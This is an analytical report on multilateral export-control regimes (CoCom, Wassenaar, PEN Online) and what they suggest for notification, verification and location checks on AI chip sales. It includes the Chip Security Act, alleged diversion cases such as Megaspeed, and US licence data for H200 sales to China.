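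The low refusal rate understates how much trade CoCom held back. In 1976 governments withdrew only 36 requests, but these were worth $187 million, more than the $162 million of sales that the committee approved. Nearly all of that value came from requests by countries other than the United States. OTA doesn't explain the withdrawals. Some deals may have collapsed for commercial reasons, and in other cases governments may have expected the United States to object. Governments also kept some awkward cases out of the committee. Britain, for example, first went directly to other governments with its plan to sell Harrier jets to China.

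More importantly, these were requests for exceptions to an embargo, so the figures leave out sales that companies never proposed because they expected the list to rule them out. The embargo could therefore have been strict even with an approval rate of around 90 percent, although that rate also means that the list was far from a complete ban.

#### Delays and suspicion

CoCom approval added an average of 40 days to most American export cases. The United States was also the main cause of delay for the other member countries. Congress's auditors examined 76 requests submitted to Washington in 1977 and found that some American officials did not know about the deadlines. The US delegation often could not tell its allies why an answer was taking so long.

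Foreign companies suspected the Americans of delaying competitors on purpose. French officials told OTA that members objected to a product until they could make it themselves. OTA also heard a simpler explanation, that the American review system was cumbersome. A country waiting for an answer couldn't easily tell which explanation was true. A veto over a rival's purchases of AI chips would arouse the same suspicion.

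#### Why members accepted refusals

CoCom could not punish a member that ignored it. Members could also declare a "national interest exception" and go ahead with a sale CoCom had refused, but a State Department official estimated that they had done so only about 12 times in 30 years.

American aid helps explain this restraint in the early years. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was worth about $1.8 billion. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. The United States never used its legal power to cut off aid to countries that broke the embargo. Members still found the committee useful. West German officials thought it made Japan more careful, and even French critics accepted the need to keep weapons from Communist countries.

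American technology gave the United States more lasting influence. Computers made up more than 60 percent of the value of approved exceptions in 1977, and the United States was the preferred or only supplier of many models. American law also required a US licence to resell American equipment from a third country. A French company reselling an American computer to Poland could therefore need US permission twice, once through CoCom and once directly.

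CoCom later used a size threshold for computers. In 1985, sales of the most powerful mainframes, those with a processing data rate above 48 million, needed the consent of all 15 members. According to *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports*, Pentagon officials called this a ban in practice, while the Commerce Department called it an informal level that brought closer scrutiny. The same threshold could therefore work as a limit or a review, depending on how one influential member intended to vote.

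Some companies also evaded the embargo. *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products* reported that subsidiaries of Japan's Toshiba and Norway's Kongsberg illegally sold the Soviet Union machines that helped make its submarines quieter. A vote in Paris could not have stopped these sales, because the companies were breaking the law. A National Academies panel in the United States still judged CoCom "reasonably effective, albeit imperfect", partly because members had recently updated the list.

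### Wassenaar: reports without a veto

The United States and its allies dissolved CoCom in 1994, after the Cold War, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination*. Two years later 33 countries, this time including Russia, set up the Wassenaar Arrangement to exchange information about exports of conventional weapons and technology with both civilian and military uses. It had 42 members by 2023, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023).

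Wassenaar members agree on a list of sensitive goods, but each country decides for itself whether to license a sale. Britain had proposed a similar system for CoCom, but it would have required a member to consult the others first. Under the rules described in GAO's *Strategy Needed to Strengthen Multilateral Export Control Regimes* (2002), a member had 60 days to report refusing a licence for one of the more sensitive goods with both civilian and military uses. Members reported refusals for the less sensitive ones together every six months. They also reported approved sales of the more sensitive goods twice a year.

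If Germany refused to sell a computer to a particular buyer, France could still sell that buyer one without consulting Germany first. France only had to inform the other members afterwards. Three similar groups, covering nuclear, missile, and chemical or biological technology, expected members to consult the refusing country before making a similar sale.

The reports often came too late to help even a willing government. GAO found that members reported refusals on time in only about 36 percent of cases between 1997 and 2001. Wassenaar's secretariat replied that the records were incomplete and that any analysis would be unreliable until it had entered them all in a new database. But any delay is a problem. The chair of one of the four groups told GAO that a month was more than enough time for a buyer to find another seller.

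In the four groups, between 45 and 65 percent of members had never reported a refusal, and three countries supplied two thirds of all the reports. A country may have refused nothing because it received few applications. Australia, France and Japan also informally discouraged companies from applying for licences they were unlikely to get, which left no refusal to report. A buyer turned away this way could then approach a seller in another country whose government did not know about the first attempt.

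The reports on approved sales were too general to identify the goods or the recipients. Even for some chip-making equipment, they gave too little detail to judge what kind of chips the importing country could make.

#### The 4,000 MTOPS dispute

In 1998 Wassenaar members considered lifting controls on all computers below 4,000 MTOPS. *High Performance Computers*, a US Commerce Department report, says that the United States and the United Kingdom objected and the other 31 members were in favour. Some of the 31 wanted to lift controls on faster machines too. Another passage names the United States as the only opponent, so Britain's position may have been less firm or may have changed.

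Because Wassenaar changes its list by consensus, even one objection could block the proposal. But neither objector could stop any of the other 31 countries from licensing the sale of a 3,000 MTOPS computer under the common rule.

The 31 countries had a reasonable case. The Commerce Department itself reported that companies in Europe and Asia made competing computers, mostly below 5,000 MTOPS. India was a significant producer, and Taiwan and Singapore could make them and had no export controls like the American ones. A buyer who was refused a 3,000 MTOPS machine in the United States could therefore look elsewhere. Above 5,000 MTOPS, a refusal would have been more effective because American companies dominated the market, although Japanese companies also competed there.

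In January 2002 the United States raised its own limit to 190,000 MTOPS while Wassenaar's was still 28,000, and several members accused it of acting alone. That September, Wassenaar members agreed to raise the common limit to 190,000 as well.

### What made an objection effective

The clearest difference between CoCom and Wassenaar was that any CoCom member could veto another member's exports, while Wassenaar's members could refuse only their own exporters. CoCom's members refused 101 requests in four years. PEN Online gives the right to object only to the importing country. Its yearly objections far outnumber CoCom's refusals, although most are temporary. The Iran channel gave each participant a veto, but it received no proposals in its last reported months.

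CoCom's refusals were harder to get around because there were few suppliers. Sweden and Switzerland were outside the committee and made some of the listed goods, but they cooperated informally and avoided serious confrontations. PEN Online works despite having 65 exporters because almost every country has joined the drug convention. Broad membership can therefore partly make up for having many suppliers, provided that members answer the notices they receive.

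CoCom's members also agreed on which countries they were worried about. Wassenaar's members never agreed on such a list, though according to the State Department they broadly agreed to deal firmly with Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. A declassified CIA analysis found that CoCom's unanimity rule made it more effective when members agreed, but could cause serious trouble when their security and trade interests diverged. In 1978, for example, President Carter refused the American company Sperry-Univac a licence to sell a computer to the Soviet news agency Tass, and a French company eventually won the contract.

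#### How far AI chips are similar

The market for AI chips is closer to CoCom's computer market than to the trade in drug-making chemicals. It is even more concentrated than CoCom's was, and American designers dominate it, so the United States can block many sales without a committee. An agreement with a veto would matter most for chips and factories outside American control, above all in China.

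Politically, the two schemes are much less similar, because CoCom's members were allies restricting sales to countries outside the group, while the MIRI draft would let two rivals veto each other's chip purchases. The Iran channel is a closer precedent for that, since Iran sat on the group that reviewed its purchases, but it covered one country's nuclear imports rather than most of the world's computing power. Chip controls have no agreed target today, and the United States itself has offered H200 chips to China.

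A treaty that required notice of every small transfer of AI chips, which are sold by the thousand, would also produce far more paperwork than CoCom faced. CoCom struggled to meet its deadlines with about a thousand requests a year. Governments exchange more than 30,000 notices a year through PEN Online, but many go unread. Combining 5,000 chips for one data centre in a single notice, and leaving out small orders, would keep the number of notices closer to what CoCom handled.

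Chips, like chemicals, are also easier to divert than large computers were. *High Performance Computers* warned in the late 1990s that machines were becoming easier to divert as they became smaller and needed less maintenance, while very large ones could still be controlled. A cluster is a very large computer, but its owner can take it apart and sell the servers separately.

PEN Online lets only the importing country object to a shipment, which would suit chips badly. If a supplier planned to send 5,000 H200s to Malaysia, the United States would have more reason to object than Malaysia but could not. By contrast, governments that import drug-making chemicals have their own reasons to keep them from traffickers. Under CoCom's rule, any member could stop the Malaysian order, including one with a competing chip maker.

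The Wassenaar Arrangement would be easier to copy, because its members keep full control over their own sales. But Taiwan and China, which matter most for future chip production, are not members, and Russia, which is, has held up decisions in the past. Faster reports of refused chip orders could help governments notice a buyer trying one country after another. Governments would still need to agree not to make a sale that another member had refused.

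## Checking that declared chips are where they should be

An official who reads that 5,000 H200s are going to a German data centre may have no reason to object, but the review achieves nothing if the chips then go somewhere else. A declaration deters lying only if the person who signs it might be caught and punished. If a smuggler expects the authorities to catch one false declaration in ten, the penalty has to be about ten times the profit to make lying unprofitable on average.

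In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate ten checks that could be running within about a year. Their ratings are based on judgement, not tests. The table combines their two kinds of video inspection.

| Check | What it can establish | Main weakness | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | The chips travelled as declared | Forged papers | Low |
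| Screening the buyer | Who owns the buyer | Gaps in ownership data | Medium |
| Auditing the seller's screening | The seller asked the right questions | Sellers may leave customers out | Medium |
| Comparing declared use with the buyer's business | The order makes sense | Front companies with a plausible business | Low |
| Site visit | The chips are there that day | Cost, dummy servers | High |
| Video inspection | The same, more cheaply | Staged or AI-generated video | Medium |
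| Random return of chips | Particular chips are in the country | Swapped serial numbers | High |
| Timing a signal | A running chip is near a known server | Blind until the chip is installed | High |
| Auditing cloud records | How much computing power each tenant received | Tenants can use several providers | Medium |

### Screening the buyer

Most sellers already collect a buyer's name, address, incorporation date and accounts. For risky orders, Avellar and Grunewald recommend that sellers also identify the buyer's owners, directors and large shareholders and check them against US blacklists, using commercial databases of company records. A seller can stop a bad sale without recovering any chips only at this stage, but these checks can't show what the buyer does later.

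It also fails if the seller screens the wrong company. The Singapore Police Force (2026) has charged three people with conspiring to defraud Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025. According to the charges, they falsely told the suppliers that a company in the Aperia Group would be the end user of the servers. If the charges are true, even a thorough check of Aperia would not have identified who really received the servers.

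#### Two suspected front companies

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released confidential figures on H200-class sales to China. By 11 May the Commerce Department had received applications for more than 3.4 million chips and approved more than 800,000. The committee highlighted approvals involving two little-known companies, Maginfra and Beijing New Matrix. Dhar reports in *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military* that New York Times journalists had visited their offices and found them empty, and that nobody there had heard of either firm.

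Many of NVIDIA's applications named the companies as possible installers of the systems in data centres. According to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*, the companies would have assembled the servers and passed them on, though it is unclear to whom. An official who checked only the final user would therefore have skipped the companies that would have handled the chips.

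Public records show that New Matrix's founder and two other main owners have links to Wise Road, a private equity firm under US sanctions. Maginfra reportedly shares staff and patents with Inspur, which has been on the US blacklist since 2023. Mast, the committee's chairman, called both "fake companies". That remains an allegation, and an empty office doesn't prove it. NVIDIA replied that all its shipments were legal and authorised, and the Commerce Department said that several agencies deliberate over each licence.

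In every application, NVIDIA and AMD rated the risk of diversion as low. Somebody could have questioned that rating by looking up the owners or visiting the address. Either nobody did, or officials knew about the links and approved the sales anyway.

### Following the delivery

Once the chips ship, an auditor can compare the licence with the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill and the warehouse's receiving log. Avellar and Grunewald rate this check low because a moderately capable smuggler can forge the papers. The check also becomes impractical after a foreign distributor resells the chips, since the auditor would need the records of companies in several countries.

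### The visits of 1998

The law behind the ten-day computer notices also required Commerce to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS that went to the listed countries. In the first year, which ended on 17 November 1998, exporters shipped 390 of these computers and Commerce visited 104, according to GAO.

| Destination | Exported | Visited | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
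| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| All others | 55 | 20 | 36% |
| Total | 390 | 104 | 27% |

Of the 286 computers that Commerce had not visited, 190 were in China, and Chinese rules blocked visits to 187 of those. Exporters had shipped 105 of the 187 before June 1998, while China still refused all visits on grounds of sovereignty. They shipped the other 82 after China had agreed to visits, but without the Chinese end-user certificate that the agreement required. Commerce didn't require exporters to obtain one until February 1999. Commerce could make little use of a right to inspect under US law without the host country's consent, and exporters had to have the paperwork in place before shipping the computer.

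Commerce reported that all 104 completed visits were favourable. But in another check, inspectors found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user. Commerce counted that check as unfinished because it was still investigating. If those two computers are included, inspectors found apparent diversion in 2 of 106 cases. The 106 were not a random sample, so this rate is a poor estimate for the other 284 machines.

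The visits were slow work, with teams of two agents typically travelling for two or three weeks at a time. Some embassy staff also made visits. Commerce complained that the duty took agents away from investigations and would soon become impossible as powerful computers got cheaper. GAO replied that Commerce could not name a case that had suffered or show when the visits would become impossible. Commerce's concern about the trend was still reasonable. When the president raised the notification threshold to 6,500 MTOPS in 1999, the threshold for visits stayed at 2,000, so officials would have had to inspect computers that nobody had to declare in advance.

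### What a visitor can and can't see

Commerce told its inspectors to record the computer's serial number and location, ask who had remote access, look for signs of military ownership, and consider whether security seemed too strict for a commercial site. A favourable result meant that they had seen the computer and noticed nothing inconsistent with its declared use.

That is good evidence of location on one day and weak evidence of use. An inspector in a hall of 5,000 H200s can see that the chips are running, but a chip training a shopping assistant looks the same as one training a military model. The operator's records add something. An auditor can estimate how much computing each tenant has done:

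operations = peak speed × utilisation × seconds of use × number of chips

A tenant that uses 100 H200s for 30 days at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed performs about 10^23 operations. That total would look odd for a small biology laboratory, but no one could tell from it what the laboratory computed.

Even evidence of location can be faked. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro over what the Department of Justice called a "systematic scheme" to divert servers to China. According to the indictment, as Avellar and Grunewald summarise it, non-working replicas with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers stood in for servers that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to verify the credentials of everyone present, check the stickers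 for tampering and test that the machines work.

Power readings like those Malaysia plans to collect would help expose replicas, because a hall full of them would draw almost no electricity. The owner could still claim that the chips were idle, or run other equipment to use power.

Inspecting by video saves the auditor a trip but is easier to fake than an in-person visit. The auditor can direct staff to a rack chosen on the spot, or ask them to hold up a code, so that a prepared recording won't work.

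### Asking for chips back

Avellar and Grunewald also propose that BIS pick serial numbers at random and ask the owners to send in those chips. An owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship each one to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, where staff would check and return it. The burden on data centres would be small, since they already replace faulty chips. In one group of 1,056 chips, operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year.

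If chips are chosen at random, a few requests can reveal a large loss. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 H200s in a Malaysian data centre have gone to China. The chance that ten randomly chosen chips are all still there is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent, so ten requests would expose the loss 89 percent of the time. Small losses are much harder to find. If only 50 chips were missing, ten requests would expose the loss about 10 percent of the time, and BIS would need nearly 300 requests for a 95 percent chance of finding it.

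BIS would first need a registry of chips' serial numbers and owners. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who could spot a chip marked with another chip's serial number.

### Timing a signal

A location check by signal needs no visitor. Each advanced chip contains a secret cryptographic key. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip uses its key to answer, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

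maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server within 2 milliseconds, it is no more than 200 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there could not answer a Singapore server in less than 26 milliseconds. A computer in Malaysia could not answer in the chip's place, because only the chip has the key needed to answer, and relaying the message to the chip would add time.

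A slow answer proves much less, because the chip may be far away, the network may be congested, or the owner may be delaying the reply on purpose. If the checker allows extra time for ordinary, indirect internet routes, a smuggler with a fast private line can make a distant chip seem nearer. Anyone who takes control of the server can falsify the measurement. The method also can't detect a theft between the factory and the data centre, because it works only when the chip is running and connected.

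Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the chip software would cost under $1 million and that a network of servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even $12.5 million is only slightly more than the price of a dozen eight-chip H200 servers on the Chinese market in October 2026.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in 2025 to require location checks. A July draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would have accepted several methods, including site audits, signal timing and certificates from US companies that kept control of their chips. An August text from the House Rules Committee (2025) gave the Commerce Department a year to require a mechanism "that permits location verification" before anyone exported a covered chip or transferred it within a foreign country.

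The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act unanimously in March 2026. By then the bill also required chip makers to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In June Huizenga (2026) offered a version for the defence bill that starts with a study of possible mechanisms, and the Senate put the act in its own defence bill.

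In early December, congressional leaders agreed to include it in the final bill, which had not become law by 5 December. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* describes the duty as "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism". The wording matters because an owner's inventory list would be much easier to falsify than a timed signal.

#### Untested technology

The Semiconductor Industry Association has warned that the required mechanisms are "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", as quoted in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a Townhall opinion piece against the bill. Supporters reply that engineers have already demonstrated signal timing on H100s (Dorsey, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, 2026). NVIDIA has since weakened the industry's case by announcing on 30 November 2026 that it would require foreign neoclouds, which specialise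 in renting out AI chips, to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for US government audits.

The demonstration showed that the technology is feasible, but the chips' owners cooperated, so it did not show whether the technology would work against smugglers. A smuggler can disconnect the chips, and the system then depends on somebody noticing that they have stopped responding and sending an inspector.

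Some critics fear that hackers could exploit the new features. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns that location functions could compromise the systems that the chips power. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, responds that the bill rules out requiring a kill switch or geofencing (disabling chips outside an approved area). This addresses concerns about deliberate remote control better than concerns about accidental flaws, which any added software could contain.

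Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, makes the more basic objection that a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it. A chip in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The Megaspeed case shows why this matters.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that began as an offshoot of a Chinese video game business. Its revenue rose from zero in 2023 to $294 million in 2024 and its assets from $33 million to $3 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026). Bloomberg reviewed trade records and found that Megaspeed bought about $4.6 billion in NVIDIA equipment, much of which it rented to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*.

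| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opened an investigation |
| February 2025 | Singapore police opened their own |
| May 2025 | Commerce asked NVIDIA for its sales records |
| June 2025 | NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed, and US officials inspected the company |
| April 2026 | NVIDIA applied to sell more than 40,000 H200s to a Chinese company tied to Megaspeed |
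| 17 November 2026 | The US government confirmed a criminal investigation |
| 25 November 2026 | Commerce's blacklisting of Megaspeed and six other firms was due for publication |

The US government suspects Megaspeed of diverting chips to China but has not publicly established that it did. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) announces no charges and doesn't give the result of the June 2025 inspection. Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed over a "significant risk" of diversion without asserting that any had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Alibaba, whose affiliate Apex is also blacklisted, denies that Apex diverted restricted chips.

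The declarations were hard to check because the evidence was in several countries. Companies under investigation in Singapore, including Megaspeed, had declared that their servers were passing through on the way to Malaysia. Singapore's police needed records from the supplier and the destination to find out whether the servers had gone further. Super Micro gave "limited cooperation", and repeated requests to the US government brought little help, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*. In February 2026 the police concluded that there was insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former director, Alice Huang, had committed offences over the declarations. They are still investigating the company.

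Singapore learned of the American interest in Megaspeed only on the day of the inspection, four months after starting its own investigation. A shared record of declared shipments would have let each government see what information the other lacked.

In April 2026, ten months after putting Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, NVIDIA applied to supply New Century Lettall Data Service. That company's past ownership traces partly to an investment firm controlled by Alice Huang's sister, a link that checking the buyer's name against the list would not have found. NVIDIA says it has not shipped any H200s to the company and will not.

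If the chips stayed in Malaysia, Hoefer's objection applies. Speedmatrix, the tenant that reportedly ran chips for Alibaba in YTL's data centre, is a subsidiary of Megaspeed. An inspector could have found every chip at the declared address, and each chip could have responded to a nearby server on time, while Alibaba used them from China. Only the rental records would have shown that Alibaba was using them.

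### Private auditors

BIS can't make all these checks itself. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency in fiscal year 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think would not fully close its resource gap. In March 2026 Aarne and Grunewald, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed using private export auditors to expand enforcement. The auditors could inspect data centres and review how sellers check their customers. BIS would accredit them, though no system for this exists yet.

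Avellar and Grunewald describe a version in which auditors would file reports in a standard format. BIS's software would compare these reports with licences and shipping records and flag any large customer without a report. Officials would read the risky cases. These checks would make it harder for a seller to avoid an audit by not mentioning a customer.

An auditor that depends on the exporter for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. BIS could hold auditors to the independence rules it set for the laboratories that test H200s. It could also choose which auditor inspects each site, so that exporters couldn't pick a lenient one.

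### How many chips are smuggled

The public figures on smuggling are in dollars and cover different things. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times figure of $1 billion in chips smuggled into China in three months. An eight-chip H200 server cost roughly $300,000 there in late 2025, so $1 billion would have bought about 27,000 chips. The conversion is rough because prices moved quickly and smugglers sold several models.

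Under the Trump administration, the Justice Department has charged 17 people in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of what it calls "billions of dollars' worth" of chips. If the charges hold up, that total is a minimum, because it leaves out smuggling by anyone the authorities haven't caught. Megaspeed's $4.6 billion doesn't belong in a count of smuggled chips, because it measures what the company bought, wherever the chips went.

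Random inspections could produce a better estimate of how many chips are missing. If BIS had a registry, picked 300 chips from it at random and located all of them, it could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the registered chips were missing.

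## Whether notification changes what is bought

Inspections and location checks affect a purchase before the chips arrive, because a buyer weighs the risk of being caught when deciding whether to file an honest notice. A company planning an order above the notification threshold can declare it, shrink it below the threshold, hide it or drop it. A notification rule changes what companies buy only if it changes which of these they choose.

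### A buyer's four choices

Declaring an order costs the buyer less than hiding it when:

chance of objection × loss if blocked < cost of hiding + chance of detection × penalty

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company would gain $40 million from 5,000 H200s after paying for them. If the agency blocks the order, the company loses that gain and another $10 million on an empty data hall, or $50 million in all. Hiding the order behind a front company costs $6 million and carries a 10 percent chance of a $100 million penalty, for an expected cost of $16 million. Staying under the threshold, by splitting the order or buying fewer chips, costs $12 million.

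An ordinary company with a 2 percent chance of an objection expects to lose only $1 million by declaring, so it declares. The table shows what a company with suspicious owners would do as the agency tightens the rule step by step. If every choice costs more than $40 million, the order is not worth placing.

| The suspect company's situation | Declare | Hide | Shrink | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
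| 60 percent chance of objection | $30m | $16m | $12m | Shrinks the order |
| The agency also adds up split orders | $30m | $16m | $42m | Hides it |
| The chance of detection also rises to 40 percent | $30m | $46m | $42m | Declares it |
| The chance of objection also rises to 90 percent | $45m | $46m | $42m | Drops it |

In this example, adding up split orders doesn't help by itself, because the company switches from a smaller lawful order to a larger hidden one. Chip makers can also design a chip that falls just below the threshold.

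### What a low objection rate can mean

Now suppose that 100 companies want to place such an order and ten of them are suspect. The agency objects to 2 percent of the notices from ordinary companies, and companies can no longer avoid notification by splitting their orders.

| How the agency treats suspect companies | Notices | Objections | Suspect companies that get the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like everyone else | 100 | 2 | About 10 |
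| Objects to 60 percent, but hiding is cheap | 90 | About 2 | About 9 |
| Objects to 60 percent, and hiding is costly | 100 | About 8 | About 4 |
| Objects to 90 percent, and hiding is costly | 90 | About 2 | None |

The objection rate is about 2 percent when the agency approves nearly everything, when suspect companies evade review, and when the agency deters them all from filing. It is highest in the intermediate case, when suspect companies still think a notice is worth trying. The agencies objected to 11 percent of computer notices in 1998 and 1999, but that rate is just as hard to interpret without knowing which sales exporters never proposed.

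Politicians and officials have had this argument about US export licences. In the first three months of 2022, the government approved 192 of 242 applications to supply blacklisted Chinese companies, denied 19 and returned 31 without action, according to Zonebourse's *Les États-Unis ont approuvé 192 licences d'exportation pour des entreprises chinoises*. Michael McCaul, then the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called the approvals unacceptable. BIS replied that exporters generally apply for sales likely to be approved, and that most of these licences were for low-technology goods. Asia Financial's *Blacklisted China Firms Got Licences For $23bn of US Goods, Tech* reported that Gregory Meeks, the committee's leading Democrat, warned against reading too much into the counts because they contained no information about the transactions.

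### The China licences of 2025 and 2026

The figures for AI chips are much better. US export licence records are normally confidential, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee can legally publish them if it finds that secrecy would harm the national interest. It did so in the November 2026 release that named Maginfra and Beijing New Matrix. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) lists requests to sell 3.4 million chips to China. BIS approved 879,868, or 26 percent, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The records run from December 2025 to May 2026 and cover H200s and MI325Xs.

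The table combines details from *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur) and *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* (Eastland and Ford).

| Buyer | Chips approved | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | Everything requested, about half from each maker |
| ByteDance | About 150,000 | About half from each maker |
| DiDi, a ride-hailing company | 99,780 | 24,780 from NVIDIA and 75,000 from AMD |
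| Alibaba | 75,000 | About 950,000 requested |
| Baidu, a search engine company | 43,000 | Everything requested |
| BYD, a car maker | 4,000 | Everything requested |

These six buyers account for about 59 percent of the approved chips.

NVIDIA received approval to sell about 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and AMD received approval to sell about the same number each to ByteDance, Tencent and DiDi. BIS may have set a ceiling of 75,000 chips per buyer from each maker, although it has not announced one. If it did, Tencent's perfect approval rate means little, because its suppliers may have known the limit and reduced their requests to fit it before filing, and the records would not show the reduction.

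#### From 3.4 million to 880,000

About 2.5 million of the requested chips had no approval, and Alibaba's unmet request makes up more than a third of them. These were not necessarily all sales that BIS prevented, because the totals for requested and approved chips don't separate refusals from applications that were cut, returned or still waiting when the records end in May. NVIDIA says the process took more than half a year, so some applications could have been pending.

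The requests also probably overstate demand. NVIDIA and AMD both applied to supply ByteDance, Tencent and DiDi, and a buyer might have planned to take chips from whichever maker got a licence first. Buyers that expect rationing also have a reason to ask for more than they need. Reported H200 orders in January were for more than 2 million chips, well below the 3.4 million in the applications, though that total also includes AMD's chips.

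Even if every licence had been approved, the makers might not have had enough chips. In a January letter to the Commerce Department, Moolenaar (2026), the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, put the available inventory at about 700,000. The requests were for nearly five times that many, and producing more would have required memory that was already scarce. A shortage would therefore have delayed many of these sales under any rule.

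Still, BIS evidently limited some purchases. Alibaba's suppliers got permission for 8 percent of the chips they wanted to sell it. Neither a shortage nor double counting explains why an approval would stop at 75,000 chips. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, told CNBC that approving about one chip in four did not look like approving everything "willy nilly".

#### From approval to delivery

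Far fewer chips reached their buyers than were approved. The records list the approved shipments as "not shipped" as of 11 May. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that "very few" shipments had taken place and called the quantity trivial (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

Sales of licensed Hopper chips then grew to $2.4 billion in the three months to October, about 2 percent of NVIDIA's revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. If each chip sold for $25,000, NVIDIA would have sold 96,000 chips, or 11 percent of the number approved for both makers.

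This is hard to reconcile with the report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all of them, NVIDIA would have charged $4,000 each, far below any plausible price. Including revenue from the previous quarter changes little, because Eastland and Ford put China's share of data-centre revenue then at less than 1 percent. Other sellers may have supplied some of the stockpile, or NVIDIA may not yet have counted the revenue. The 600,000 figure could also be wrong, since it comes from unnamed sources.

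The gap between approvals and deliveries is poor evidence of American restraint because the Chinese government was also turning the chips away. James reported in August that each company had to keep most of its US-licensed allowance outside the mainland. NVIDIA halted these shipments in November, after the scandal that had led its chief executive, Jensen Huang, to resign. Dilin Wu, a strategist at the broker Pepperstone, thought the company was trying to reassure regulators.

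Some gap between approvals and purchases is normal even without such troubles. BIS said in 2023 that its licences were generally valid for four years and that exporters did not fully use many of them. Six months after an approval, the buyer may simply not have placed the order yet.

#### Approvals for listed military companies

Critics objected more to the buyers than to the total. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which are all on the Defense Department's 2026 list of Chinese military companies, received approval for a combined 272,000 chips, 31 percent of the total. McGuire, the former US official, called this "astonishing" and questioned whether Commerce had done any serious security review. Meeks, who in 2023 had cautioned against judging licences by their counts, said that BIS seemed to have approved these with "little scrutiny".

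The dates weaken part of the criticism. Eastland and Ford report that only Tencent, on the list since January 2025, was formally on it when BIS approved the licences. The Defense Department briefly added the other three in February 2026, withdrew that list, and restored them in June, at least a month after the approvals. However, the February list had already given BIS notice of the department's suspicions. Tencent's 150,000 chips are harder to explain, because the company was already listed. Being on the list doesn't by itself prohibit a company from buying American chips, but the January 2026 rule requires exporters to confirm that no military user is involved.

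Commerce replied that the January rule imposes "significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants, according to Goel in *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*. BIS added that several agencies consult on each decision and that it had told Congress about rejections as well as approvals. NVIDIA said the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. These replies describe the procedure, but neither Commerce nor NVIDIA explained publicly what had satisfied officials about Tencent.

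The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. If so, BIS was hurrying approvals while also limiting how many chips buyers could get. Capping the number of chips is quick compared with finding out who will use them, which takes months. BIS could therefore have cut Alibaba's order by more than 90% without learning much about the company.

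#### Why notice alone would probably have done less

All of these sales needed a licence. Under a notification rule that treats silence as consent, the same officials would probably have achieved no more than these figures show, because the rule would have allowed every sale they had not finished examining.

Past processing times suggest that the agency would have struggled to decide many cases within a 30-day review period. The average licence application involving China took 77 days in the 2022 budget year, against 40 days for all destinations, according to CNA's *US approved 70% of export license applications from China in 2022*. The agency would have had to decide a typical China case in less than half the usual time, or object just to keep it open. Notification could therefore restrict purchases as much as licensing only if officials were willing to object whenever they were unsure.

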